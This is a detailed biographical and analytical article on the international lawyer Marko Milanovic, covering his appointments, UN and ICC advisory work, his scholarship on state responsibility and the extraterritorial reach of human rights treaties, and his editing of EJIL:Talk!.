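# Marko Milanovic: international lawyer, University of Reading professor and former editor of EJIL:Talk!

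## Education, academic posts and public appointments

Marko Milanovic is a Serbian international lawyer and Professor of Public International Law at the University of Reading, in England. He is best known for his scholarship on whether a state's human rights obligations apply when it acts outside its territory. He also writes on state responsibility and the law of armed conflict. He edited EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL), until the end of 2025.

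International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight and whom they must protect. Human rights treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, require the states that join them to respect and protect individuals' rights in both peace and war. The rules of state responsibility determine when conduct counts as a state's own, when it breaches international law and what follows from the breach, such as a duty to pay compensation. Individuals are separately liable under international criminal law for war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can try them.

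### From Belgrade to Reading

Milanovic took his first law degree at the University of Belgrade and a master's in law (LL.M) at the University of Michigan, according to his University of Reading staff page, *Professor Marko Milanovic*. In 2006/2007 he clerked for Judge Thomas Buergenthal at the International Court of Justice. He then completed a doctorate at Cambridge on the extraterritorial application of human rights treaties. The thesis won the Cambridge law faculty's Yorke Prize, according to Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*. Oxford University Press published his book on the same subject in 2011.

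Milanovic rose from lecturer to associate professor at the University of Nottingham, which promoted him to Professor of Public International Law from 1 August 2018. He was also co-director of its Human Rights Law Centre, founded in 1993, by March 2022, when the Athens PIL Discussion Group's *International Law and the War in Ukraine* (2022) introduced him under that title. The university's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* states that the centre ran an annual intensive course for British armed forces lawyers, trained Foreign Office staff and, between 2014 and 2019, completed 38 reports for the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency.

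He moved to Reading within the next eleven months. On 22 February 2023 he gave his inaugural lecture there, *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, on the rule that forbids one state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide. He directs Global Law at Reading, a research group whose staff combine scholarship with policy work. The group has run a seminar series with outside speakers since 2015.

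Since September 2025 he has also held the Raoul Wallenberg Visiting Chair in Human Rights and Humanitarian Law at Lund, in Sweden, an appointment that runs until August 2027. Lund's law faculty and the Raoul Wallenberg Institute host the chair together, with funding from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. One of the wider project's three research areas covers technological change, digitalisation and AI, but Lund University's *Professor Marko Milanovic appointed as Raoul Wallenberg Visiting Chair* lists his own current interests as armed conflict, state responsibility, accountability for grave crimes and cyberlaw. He previously held visiting posts at Michigan, Columbia, Deakin, Bologna, the University of the Philippines, Union University in Belgrade and the Geneva Academy.

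He was Secretary-General of the European Society of International Law while a lecturer at Nottingham. By the time he was an associate professor, he had become its Vice-President, according to the society's *Marko Milanovic*. He sat on its executive board in both roles.

Milanovic also has a smaller legal practice alongside his university posts. He is an Academic Expert at Doughty Street Chambers, a set of barristers in London, and has acted as counsel, adviser or expert witness in national courts, in arbitrations, at the European Court of Human Rights and at the International Court of Justice. Doughty Street Chambers highlights his work on *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a case before the European Court's Grand Chamber that covered the shooting down of the airliner MH17 in 2014. He represented the Nottingham centre, a third-party intervener, which is an outside body that the court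 allows to submit arguments. Judges of the European Court, the UK Supreme Court and the Supreme Court of Canada have cited his scholarship, as has the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law.

In 2022 the legal office of NATO's Allied Command Operations gave Milanovic its Serge Lazareff Prize for excellence in legal services, and the British Academy awarded him a Mid-Career Fellowship for a project on the law on intelligence sharing in multinational military operations. He has been a Senior Fellow of NATO's cyber defence centre and advises the ICC Prosecutor on cyber-enabled crimes. He is also co-general editor of the Tallinn Manual 3.0, an expert study of international law and cyber operations that is now in preparation.

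### Belarus and Ukraine

In *Chatting with Marko Milanovic*, a March 2023 interview with Völkerrechtsblog, Milanovic said that international law had never disappointed him. He thought that, like most legal systems, it has trouble with enforcement and is torn between serving the powerful and protecting the weak from them. His public appointments have mostly concerned this problem of enforcement, including establishing what happened and working out who could be held responsible, and where.

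The first concerned Belarus. In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, in power since 1994, declared victory in a disputed presidential election, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. In March 2021 the UN Human Rights Council asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, to examine all alleged violations in the country since 1 May 2020. That May, Bachelet appointed three experts to assist her: Karinna Moskalenko of Russia, Susan Bazilli of Canada and Milanovic. Their task included collecting and preserving evidence and, where possible, identifying those responsible, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham expert appointed to UN Human Rights Office fact-finding mission on Belarus* (2021).

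Belarus refused to cooperate and kept the investigators out, so Bachelet's office (OHCHR) based its account on 145 first-hand interviews, 170 submissions from the public and more than 400 other items, including medical records, videos and court documents. It also obtained material from sources with access to the security forces' internal records. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than that for a criminal conviction and requires enough verified information to satisfy an ordinarily prudent observer, with reasonable certainty, that an incident happened.

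OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Belarus* (2022) reported that at least 37,000 people were arbitrarily arrested between May 2020 and May 2021, about 13,500 of them from 9 to 14 August 2020. Riot police beat demonstrators and passers-by with batons, mostly from behind, judging by their injuries, and fired rubber-coated steel bullets at people from close range. Guards tortured detainees, and some of the abuse amounted to rape. OHCHR also found an active policy of shielding the perpetrators.

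Police and security services are organs of the state, so under the rules of state responsibility, what they did to protesters was Belarus's own breach of the human rights treaties it had joined. Individual guilt is harder to establish, and OHCHR was careful about it. Given the scale of the arrests and the signs of official direction, it thought the evidence warranted further assessment under international criminal law, but it did not declare that anyone had committed crimes against humanity. The conclusions are the High Commissioner's, and OHCHR thanked the three experts without separating their contributions, so no particular finding can be credited to Milanovic. In March 2024 the Human Rights Council set up a new group of independent experts on Belarus, which included Moskalenko and Bazilli but not Milanovic.

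Milanovic's Ukrainian appointment came within weeks of the Belarus report. On 29 March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government announced a legal task force to help it seek justice for victims of Russian crimes. The Prosecutor General, Iryna Venediktova, welcomed the group, whose members included the barristers Amal Clooney, Helena Kennedy and Richard Hermer and a former president of the UK Supreme Court, David Neuberger. Milanovic and Andrew Clapham of the Graduate Institute in Geneva were among the academics supporting them, and everyone worked without pay.

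According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Government of Ukraine Announces the Creation of a Legal Task Force* (2022), the lawyers were to advise on accountability proposals in the UN and regional organisations, on how Ukraine should cooperate with the ICC, and on civil and criminal cases in national courts, where they might also appear. Some of those cases could rest on universal jurisdiction, which allows a state to prosecute certain grave crimes regardless of where they took place or who committed them. Microsoft offered free technical help with securing and analysing evidence. The government did not say which of these tasks Milanovic would do.

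### The 2024 panel on ICC arrest warrants

Milanovic and Sandesh Sivakumaran, of Cambridge, were academic advisers to a panel of outside lawyers that the ICC's Prosecutor, Karim Khan, convened in January 2024. Khan asked the panel to review his case before he applied for arrest warrants over the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza. Its six members were Adrian Fulford, who had presided over the ICC's first trial; Theodor Meron, a former president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia; Clooney; Kennedy; the barrister Danny Friedman; and Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a former deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office.

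Khan asked the panel only whether the applications met the standard for a warrant under article 58 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the ICC. Judges may issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a person has committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. OHCHR had used much the same standard for Belarus. The panel did not consider admissibility, which includes whether the ICC should defer to a national court that is dealing with the matter. It read the applications and the underlying witness statements, expert evidence, videos and photographs, and attended review sessions in The Hague and online.

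In *Report of the Panel of Experts in International Law*, Fulford, Meron and colleagues (2024) unanimously backed all five of Khan's applications on 20 May 2024, the day he announced them. They began with jurisdiction because Israel has not joined the ICC. Palestine has joined, and the court's judges had ruled in 2021 that the court's jurisdiction extends to Palestine. The ICC could therefore deal with crimes by anyone in Gaza or the West Bank, and with crimes by Palestinians in Israel.

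Next came a question of IHL, because some war crimes exist only in an international conflict. The panel saw two conflicts running side by side. One, between Israel and Hamas, was non-international, since Hamas is an armed group and not a state. The other, between Israel and Palestine, was international, and the panel offered three alternative grounds for saying so:

- Palestine is a state, and Israel used force on its territory without its consent.
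- Both are parties to the Geneva Conventions, which treat a conflict between two parties as international.
- Israel occupied at least some Palestinian territory.

The case therefore did not depend on settling whether Palestine meets every test of statehood in general international law.

The Hamas suspects were Yahya Sinwar, Mohammed Deif and Ismail Haniyeh. The panel found reasonable grounds to believe that the three shared a common plan that necessarily involved war crimes and crimes against humanity. The charges covered the killing of hundreds of civilians, the taking of at least 245 hostages, and the rape and torture of captives.

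The charges against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its defence minister, Yoav Gallant, centred on starvation as a method of warfare. The panel reasoned that people in Gaza had relied heavily on Israel for essential supplies even before the war. In its view, Israel was entitled to make sure that aid did not reach the enemy, but not to restrict it arbitrarily, and once Israeli troops held substantial parts of Gaza, Israel had an occupier's duty to see that civilians were supplied. The panel therefore counted the siege, the closed crossings, the cuts to water and electricity and the limits on food, fuel and medicine as acts depriving civilians of what they needed to survive. As evidence that the two men had made essential contributions to a common plan, it cited their own statements and those of other officials, the systematic character of the deprivation, and their seats in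 the cabinets that ran the war. The panel left the decision on the warrants to the judges.

Critics mostly questioned whether Khan should have had such a panel at all. Norman Feder, a Tel Aviv lawyer, argued in *ICC Prosecutor Tapped External Panel to Review Evidence* (2024) that nothing in the Rome Statute lets a prosecutor give his evidence to an outside group for review. Article 42(9) provides for advisers, but on "specific issues", and article 42(1) forbids the prosecutor's office to act on outside instructions. The panel's members had already defended it in a *Financial Times* article on the day of the announcement, writing that inviting outside experts to an evidence review was "not unusual" and that other international prosecutors had formed panels before. Feder objected that they had named no precedent and that past practice does not create legal authority.

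That answer is fair but limited, and the textual argument also has gaps. Whether a set of applications meets article 58 is arguably a specific issue, and advice is not an instruction if the prosecutor is free to ignore it.

Feder's argument about impartiality was stronger. The statute requires the prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally, while outside experts have a weaker duty or none. They saw what Khan chose to show them and could not test the witnesses. Khan never explained how he had picked them, or what the two academic advisers were for. These points count most against the panel's closing assurance that Khan's process had been "fair, rigorous and independent", which went beyond the question he had asked it. They matter less for its reading of the law, which anyone can check.

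One of Feder's complaints involved Milanovic personally. The ICC's code of conduct requires the prosecutor's staff to avoid public statements likely to prejudice proceedings, and Feder thought the publicity around the panel breached it. His examples included the newspaper article and an EJIL:Talk! post in which Milanovic and Clooney announced the report on the day it came out. He blamed Khan for the breach, since the code does not bind outsiders in the same way. He alleged a risk of prejudice but did not show that any judge had been swayed.

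## Scholarship on state responsibility and human rights abroad

Most of Milanovic's scholarship concerns when states are responsible for atrocities and what human rights obligations they have to people outside their borders.

### How a state can be responsible for genocide

In 1993 Bosnia and Herzegovina took Serbia and Montenegro to the International Court of Justice, alleging genocide in the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. No international court had ruled on a state's responsibility for genocide before. While the case was pending, Milanovic's *State Responsibility for Genocide* (2006) set out how a lawyer should work through such a claim.

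Milanovic's method depends on distinguishing primary rules from secondary ones. Primary rules, such as the ban on genocide, define what states must and must not do. Secondary rules are the general rules of state responsibility, which apply to breaches of every kind. Lawyers had long argued over whether a state must be at fault to be responsible. Milanovic followed the International Law Commission in thinking that the secondary rules contain no general answer, because each primary rule determines whether fault is required.

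The primary rule on genocide, in the 1948 Genocide Convention, requires the perpetrator to commit one of five acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, with intent to destroy that group at least in part. Killing people to drive the rest out of a territory can be a crime against humanity, but it is genocide only if the killer also intends to destroy the group. Milanovic did not think this made crimes against humanity less grave than genocide, and gave the example of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, who mostly killed people of their own ethnic group.

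Milanovic answered "yes and no" to the question of whether a state can commit such a crime. A state acts only through people, so there must be a criminally responsible individual. If the rules of attribution connect that individual's act to a state, the state is also responsible for it. The individual faces punishment, but the state's responsibility is not criminal. It must stop the conduct and repair the harm. The Commission had considered a special category of state crimes but dropped it from the articles it finished in 2001.

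Killings are easy to attribute to a state when its own soldiers or police commit them, but many of the killers in Bosnia belonged to Bosnian Serb forces that were not formally Serbia's. Milanovic returned to this problem in *State Responsibility for Acts of Non-State Actors*, where he discussed two ways of attributing such a group's acts to a state. If the group depends on the state so heavily that it is in effect a state organ, everything it does counts as the state's conduct. If the state only directs or controls a particular operation, it is responsible only for that operation.

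In February 2007 the ICJ found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but that the killings were not attributable to Serbia on either ground. It held that Bosnia had not proved genocidal intent for the other atrocities, but that Serbia had breached its separate duties to prevent and punish genocide. Milanovic had predicted that the main difficulty would be establishing the facts, and to a large extent it was. He later criticised the judges for declining to ask Serbia for confidential military documents. The legal test also mattered, because the court rejected the looser "overall control" standard that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used.

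The 2006 article also dealt with a state that destroys part of its own population without directly injuring any other state. Every state has a legal interest in the ban on genocide, and Milanovic thought that any of them could probably sue if both sides had accepted the ICJ's authority to hear the case. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019, and he discussed the case on EJIL:Talk!

### *Banković* and *Behrami*

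A state may kill someone without having owed that person any obligation under a human rights treaty. Article 1 of the European Convention requires states to secure its rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", and many similar treaties have such a clause. For years the leading decision on the clause was the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Banković* (2001). NATO aircraft had bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade in April 1999, killing 16 people. The court never examined whether the bombing was lawful, because it held that the victims had not been within the NATO states' jurisdiction.

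The judges had relied on the meaning of jurisdiction in general international law, which is a state's legal entitlement to make and enforce rules, mostly within its borders. Milanovic, then at the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights, disagreed, arguing in "From Compromise to Principle" that the word has a different meaning in human rights law. ECHR Blog's *Jurisdiction Revisited Once More* (2008) drew attention to the article before it was published. In the book that followed, he defined jurisdiction in human rights treaties as "power, authority, or control, either over people or over territory". Sarah Cleveland of Columbia Law School, who quoted the definition in *A Response to Milanovic* (2011), explained that the test is therefore whether a state exercises authority, lawfully or not. An invader has no legal entitlement to govern, so a test based on entitlement would exempt the conduct that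 most needs scrutiny.

In 2007 the Strasbourg court refused to hear two more cases, *Behrami* and *Saramati*, this time on attribution. In Kosovo, an unexploded NATO cluster bomb had killed one boy and blinded his brother, and KFOR, the NATO-led force there, had detained a man for months without trial. The judges attributed both the failure to clear the bomb and the detention to the United Nations, which is not a party to the Convention. They reasoned that KFOR's acts were the UN's because the Security Council had authorised the force and kept "ultimate authority and control" over it.

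Milanovic and the Belgrade lawyer Tatjana Papić replied in a 2009 article, "As Bad as It Gets". They argued that the court had confused the Security Council's power to delegate with the question of who controls soldiers when they act. Under the general rules of responsibility, attribution follows control over the conduct, and national governments keep much of that control. Attributing an act to the UN also does not relieve a state of responsibility, since the same act can be attributed to both.

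The court moved some way towards them in *Al-Jedda* (2011), about a man whom British forces interned in Iraq for more than three years. It held the UK responsible because the Security Council had not controlled the detention. It distinguished *Behrami* on its facts and did not overrule it. In *Al-Skeini and Al-Jedda in Strasbourg*, Milanovic (2012) counted the treatment of dual attribution among the judgment's significant developments.

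### Three models of jurisdiction and one air strike

Milanovic (2011), in *Extraterritorial application of human rights treaties*, expanded his Cambridge thesis into a general account of when such treaties apply abroad. He focused mostly on the European Court, partly because states listen to it and partly because he thought its case law was the most confused. *Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties: An Overview* (2011), his summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, describes three models. Their differences are easiest to see when all three are applied to one hypothetical case, in which a state's aircraft bomb a house in a foreign town that the state does not control and kill a man inside.

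On the spatial model, a state has jurisdiction where it has effective control over territory. The state did not control this town, so the man had no rights against it, and his family has no case even if the pilot knew that he was harmless. Milanovic objected that the state could have respected the man's rights without controlling the town. Judges who find such results hard to accept tend to shrink the territory from a region to a base or a single building. The House of Lords did this for Baha Mousa, an Iraqi who died in a British military prison in Basra, by likening the prison to an embassy. In *Six Iraqis in Strasbourg*, Milanovic plainly found that comparison absurd.

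Under the personal model, the test is instead whether the state has authority and control over an individual, the usual example being custody. The man in the house was not in custody, so on a narrow reading he is again unprotected. But Milanovic saw no reason why holding someone in a cell should count as control when the power to kill that person with a missile does not. If killing counts, however, so does any other act that can violate a person's rights. The test then excludes nobody, and judges can limit it only by drawing an arbitrary line.

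Milanovic proposes separate thresholds for two kinds of human rights duty. States have a negative duty to respect rights, for example by not killing without sufficient justification, and a positive duty to secure them, which includes protecting people from private violence. Securing rights usually takes police, courts and laws, so he would tie that duty to control over territory. The duty to respect rights would have no territorial limit, since a state can always refrain from a specific act. A state that killed a man by bombing territory it did not control would therefore have to justify killing him, but it would not have had to protect him from a local gang.

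This means only that a court would have to consider whether the strike was unlawful. Milanovic thought judges were using jurisdiction to avoid that question, torn between a belief that rights are universal and a fear of imposing duties that armies could not meet. He preferred that they apply the treaties flexibly and explain why. In *Reply to Raustiala, McGuinness, Parrish and Cleveland* (2011), he wrote that he could live with a "very deferential and cursory review" of the killing of an Afghan civilian in active combat, given the lack of reliable facts and the need to protect intelligence sources.

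### Objections to the proposal

Cleveland, who had recently left a senior legal post at the US State Department, was the most enthusiastic of the four American professors who commented on the book for Opinio Juris. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges each state to "respect" and to "ensure" the rights of individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The United States reads this as excluding everyone abroad. Under Milanovic's approach, the territorial words could limit only the duty to ensure. Cleveland thought this fitted the drafting history and offered Washington a way out of its isolation, but she still wanted to know which obligations belong to each duty. The European Convention's wording is also less helpful to this approach, because article 1 uses the single verb "secure".

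In *A Response to Milanovic* (2011), Kal Raustiala found the distinction reasonable but doubted that courts could separate jurisdiction from the merits. The US Supreme Court had made practical considerations part of the test when it decided whether the Constitution protected prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Milanovic accepted that the separation was difficult, but thought judges would have less reason to use jurisdiction to avoid the merits once they trusted the treaties to work abroad.

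Others worried about how governments would react. Peggy McGuinness, in *Milanovic on Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* (2011), suggested that courts might start from a presumption against applying treaties abroad and so push states to settle the matter themselves. Parrish (2011), in *A Response to Milanovic: The Lure of Extraterritoriality*, saw some value in the confusion, because powerful states might refuse to join a treaty if courts made it clear that it applied wherever their armies went. Milanovic conceded that this danger was real, though not inevitable, and favoured moving in small steps. Parrish named no treaty that a state had rejected for this reason, so the objection remains a plausible guess.

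Samantha Besson, then at the University of Fribourg, treated jurisdiction as a relationship of political and legal authority in *The Extraterritoriality of the ECHR*. On this view, a state has human rights duties towards people whom it claims to govern by giving them reasons to obey, and coercion alone is not enough. Bombing does not give people reasons to obey, so a man bombed in a house would seem to fall outside the treaty.

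In *A Comment on Samantha Besson's Article on the Extraterritorial Application*, Milanovic (2012) complained that Besson had not tested her theory on a single concrete case. He listed several, including an Afghan civilian killed on patrol, a British soldier killed by friendly fire and Alexander Litvinenko, the former Russian security officer poisoned with polonium in London in 2006. In *A Response by Samantha Besson*, Besson (2012) answered that philosophical argument is bound to be abstract and that its consequences do not decide whether it is sound. She also pointed out that he had ignored her specific arguments against his book.

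Besson was right about that. She argues that even if a state has harmed an interest that human rights protect, that does not prove it owed the victim a human rights duty. This bears directly on Milanovic's model, because he moves quickly from a state's ability to refrain to its obligation to refrain, and his comment does not fill that gap. His request for examples was still fair, because judges have to decide cases and Besson accepted that her approach would leave some people unprotected.

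### What the European Court has decided since

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Al-Skeini* in July 2011, as the book was going to press. The case concerned Baha Mousa and five other Iraqis killed by British troops in occupied Basra, the other five during patrols and similar operations. The House of Lords had held that only Mousa was protected, but the Strasbourg court held that all six were, and that the UK had failed to investigate the other five deaths properly. It relied on Britain having taken over powers in Basra that a government normally exercises. Milanovic read this as an attempt to limit the personal model by mixing it with the spatial one. The court's reasoning did not help people bombed in a place where the attacking state exercised no such powers.

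In January 2021, the court addressed such attacks in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, which concerned the five days in August 2008 when Russian forces fought their way into Georgia. The judges held that fighting for control of an area "in a context of chaos" meant that Russia had neither effective control of territory nor authority over individuals, so the Convention did not cover its military operations on those days. They said earlier cases were different because they involved isolated and specific acts. Milanovic called the judgment "exemplary only in its arbitrariness" (quoted in Gavron and Leach 2021), and one dissenting judge described it as a "pernicious progeny" of *Banković*. Longobardo and Wallace's *The 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II)* (2022) also found the reasoning unconvincing.

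Other rulings that year made the line look stranger. In February, in *Hanan v. Germany*, the court considered an air strike that a German colonel had ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009. Van Baelen (2021) thought the judgment remarkable for finding jurisdiction at all, though the court found it only for the duty to investigate and held that Germany had complied. In September it held Russia responsible for killing Litvinenko, because his poisoners had exercised physical power over his life at close range. The Convention therefore applied to his murder in London, though it might not apply to the shelling of a town.

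The Grand Chamber reconsidered its position in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), in which Milanovic had represented the Nottingham centre as an intervener. It held that Russia had exercised authority and control over the people affected by its military attacks in Ukraine from 2014 until 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. The court said that planned attacks on this scale, aimed at taking territory, were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". Strasbourg Observers (2025) called the ruling a watershed for the law on the conduct of hostilities. Milanovic's model would give the same outcome for a different reason. He would bind any state that can refrain from killing, whereas the court relied on Russia's planning and aims in the war.

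Three months later, a smaller chamber's ruling in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025) showed how much that difference matters. On 12 August 2008, the last day of the fighting in Georgia, a missile carrying cluster munitions hit the main square in Gori, killing the Dutch journalist Stan Storimans and wounding two colleagues. Dutch investigators identified it as an Iskander, a type that only Russia possessed, and concluded that Georgian troops had already left the town. The Dutch government argued that there was no chaos where the missile was launched or where it landed. The judges nevertheless followed the 2021 ruling, because the Ukraine judgment concerned a different conflict and different evidence. They dismissed the complaint about the killing but found that Russia had breached its duty to investigate it. They awarded €10,000 to the family and €10,000 to each of the wounded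 men.

That is close to the reverse of what Milanovic proposed. The Convention required Russia to find out who had fired at the square, but not to refrain from firing at it. His complaint about *Georgia v. Russia (II)* therefore still applies, and the family of the man in the bombed house could not know in advance whether they had a case. The court has not become generally more willing to apply the Convention abroad, either. In October 2025 it also held that 21 Iraqis who alleged ill-treatment during a joint operation with Danish troops near Basra had been outside Denmark's jurisdiction, according to the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026).

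### When IHL and human rights law conflict

If the Convention does apply to an air strike, the strike could comply with IHL and still breach Article 2, which permits killing only when "absolutely necessary" for a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. IHL allows a party to attack enemy fighters even when they pose no immediate threat, and allows civilian deaths that are not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

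The traditional answer is *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one, with IHL as the specific law for war. Milanovic rejected it in the last chapter of his book. He distinguished between avoiding a conflict by interpreting the two rules consistently and resolving it by letting one rule displace the other. In articles from the same period he argued that *lex specialis* is at most an aid to interpretation. Some rules conflict so directly that no honest reading can reconcile them, and then only a political decision by states can settle the matter.

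*Al-Jedda* raised a similar problem, because the UN Charter gives its own obligations priority over those in other treaties. The UK argued that a Security Council resolution had required it to intern people. The court avoided the conflict by presuming that the Council does not mean to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly. In *Hassan v. UK* (2014), the court stretched interpretation a long way to avoid a conflict. It read the Convention's right to liberty in the light of IHL and accepted the internment of prisoners in an international conflict, although the text does not list internment among the permitted grounds for detention.

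Killing has been harder for the court to address than detention, and for years it said little about IHL at all. Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, argued that the Ukraine judgment had ended that reluctance. If so, Milanovic's two concerns are now connected, because judges who accept jurisdiction over a battlefield must also decide which killings in war are lawful.

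### Edited collections and citations

Milanovic has also edited three collections, including one with Michael Wood, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, on the ICJ's opinion about Kosovo's declaration of independence. He co-edited *Secondary Rules of Primary Importance in International Law* with Gábor Kajtár and Başak Çalı. It covers matters such as attribution and evidence, and returns to the distinction on which he based his genocide article.

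According to the University of Reading, judges of the European Court, the supreme courts of the UK and Canada, the High Court of England and Wales, and the Federal Court of Malaysia have cited his work. The university does not name the judgments, so it is unclear from its list whether his work changed the result of any case.

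## Editing EJIL:Talk! and commenting on current events

Milanovic has commented on wars, judgments and diplomatic disputes on EJIL:Talk! since December 2008, sometimes on the day of the event. As an editor for 13 of those years, he also helped decide what other people could publish there.

### The blog and its editors

The boards of the *European Journal of International Law* launched EJIL:Talk! on 9 December 2008, with Dapo Akande as its first editor. Opinio Juris' *Welcome to the EJIL* (2008) quoted an email from the journal's editor-in-chief, Joseph Weiler, who called the blog an experiment and "decidedly not a bandwagon effect". In the blog's *EJIL:Talk! Is 10 Years Old* (2018), Akande recalled that lawyers had been used to waiting many months, perhaps a year, for any commentary on a "recent" case.

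Members of the journal's advisory board were meant to take turns hosting the blog for about six weeks each, but Akande was still an editor ten years later. In the blog's first week, he invited Milanovic, a Cambridge doctoral student he had never met, to guest-blog for a few weeks. Milanovic's first three posts marked the 60th anniversary of the Genocide Convention, the subject of his 2006 article.

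Milanovic stepped down as editor at the end of 2025. His farewell post, EJIL:Talk!'s *Happy New Year; Farewell (Not Really)*, says that he had written for the blog since December 2008 and had been an editor for 13 years, so he became an editor in about 2012 or 2013. The journal's announcement, EJIL:Talk!'s *EJIL News!*, instead gave 13 years as the length of his involvement with the blog, which was 17 years old by then, although it also said that he had been there "from the very beginning".

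In the blog's early days, the editors wrote most of the posts themselves and asked other people for the rest. By 2018 they were receiving several submissions almost every day, and by the time Milanovic left, they were deciding on dozens a week, corresponding with authors and fixing technical faults. They published about a third of what they received in 2025, and nearly all of it was unsolicited. Milanovic told Völkerrechtsblog in 2023 that he most enjoyed reading and learning from other people's work, and least enjoyed dealing with "(some) authors".

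He continued to write throughout. Eight of the blog's 20 most-read posts in 2025 were his, including the top three, which were on the Israeli and American attacks on Iran and the recognition of Palestine. Akande pointed out that 2014 was the only year without a Milanovic post in the top five. Readership figures cannot show whether his analysis was right. The journal said his commentary "set many of the parameters of subsequent discussions", but it did so in a farewell tribute. There is some support for the claim in the 2025 list, which includes a reply to him by another lawyer, Guglielmo Verdirame, on Britain's recognition of Palestine.

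Milanovic also resigned from the journal's Executive Board, so he no longer has any editorial role, though he still writes for the blog. Its editors are now Julian Arato, Nehal Bhuta, Wanshu Cong, Devika Hovell, Miles Jackson and Justina Uriburu. EJIL issued its policy on generative AI in July 2026, after he had left, so the policy is not evidence of his views.

### The dispute over Israeli military authors

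In August 2023, while Milanovic was an editor, EJIL:Talk! ran three posts on how to identify customary international humanitarian law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. The posts came from a panel at a conference organised by the legal branch of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and two IDF legal advisers wrote one of the posts.

A group of scholars and practitioners objected the following month, a few weeks before the Hamas attack and the war in Gaza. Their *Joint Open Letter to the Editorial Board* of EJIL:Talk! expressed "profound disappointment" that the editors had given the Israeli military a platform. They thought the blog appeared to be legitimising the scholarship of an army engaged in war crimes.

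The editors published the letter together with their *Response to the Letter to the Editors*. They thanked the signatories for raising "important and difficult issues" and acknowledged that Israel had seriously violated international law, but said that they judged submissions by content, not by who wrote them or where the writers worked. They saw nothing controversial in the content of these posts. They also agreed that they should not publish work aimed at promoting international crimes. They admitted that they were divided on whether publishing papers from an IDF conference helped to legitimise the IDF. The response was collective, so it does not show which view Milanovic held.

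Stewart Manley returned to the dispute two years later, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Editorial Decision-Making in Times of Controversy* (2025). He argued that publication does not legitimise an author if the reviewers don't see the author's name, because they can approve only the content. He made an exception for commissioned work and symposia, where editors have usually approved the contributors, or at least the conference, in advance, which readers may reasonably see as an endorsement.

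The posts of August 2023 formed a symposium, so Manley's exception covers them. The symposium format also weakens the editors' defence, since a policy of judging only content is hard to apply to papers that arrive as a set from a conference with a known host. There was still a case for publishing them, because customary law depends partly on what armies do and what their lawyers believe the law requires, and an account from military lawyers is useful to people who distrust them. The editors could have explained this in an introduction to the symposium, or asked a critic to contribute. Manley recommended both kinds of step for controversial work and warned that fierce public criticism can lead editors to censor themselves.

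### *The Gambia v. Myanmar* in three days

Milanovic's posts on *The Gambia v. Myanmar* show how his rapid commentary works and how much a first reading can establish. The case concerned Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The International Court of Justice's judgment, delivered on 19 November 2026, examined killings, sexual violence and the burning of villages during the army's "clearance operations". The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the Court's first such finding against any state.

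Myanmar's soldiers were plainly the state's own, unlike the killers at Srebrenica, and the judges disagreed mainly about intent. Governments rarely announce that they mean to destroy a group, so a court usually has to infer that intent from what their forces did. Under the ICJ's strict test, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, so the claim fails if the evidence is equally consistent with a plan to drive people out.

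Milanovic published *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on EJIL:Talk! the same day. He reported the vote and the remedy, a programme of restitution and compensation on which Myanmar must report within two years. He then discussed the joint dissent by six judges, who accused the majority of repeating the court's old tests but applying them more loosely, and so blurring genocide with ethnic cleansing. Milanovic warned that he had not had time to digest the opinions fully. His provisional view was that the court had not expanded the definition of genocide, at least not beyond reasonable interpretation, but had approached fact-finding more flexibly than before.

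He suggested that the difference was partly due to the ICJ's sources. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ had worked from the judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and had an incentive to stay consistent with them. For Myanmar, it relied mainly on UN investigators.

By the next day he had read the judgment and the separate opinions. In the first part of EJIL:Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), he identified one clear departure from earlier case law, on the duty to prevent genocide, which his first post had not mentioned. He still thought the definition of genocidal intent was the same, though he now saw "a bit of interpretative loosening". He also welcomed the clarification that the "only reasonable inference" test does not require genocide to be the perpetrators' only aim. For example, an army's aim of taking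 a group's land does not disprove that it also intends to destroy the group.

He partly agreed with the dissenters on evidence. In his view, the majority kept the high standard of proof, but its overall assessment of the facts was "substantially more flexible" than in the past. He meant this as a description, and treated whether the judges should have been more flexible as a separate question. He wrote that there were many reasons on both sides, and that they rested on values and even ideological assumptions that nobody escapes. He judged the majority's approach "legitimate on the whole" but declined to say whether he would have decided the case the same way.

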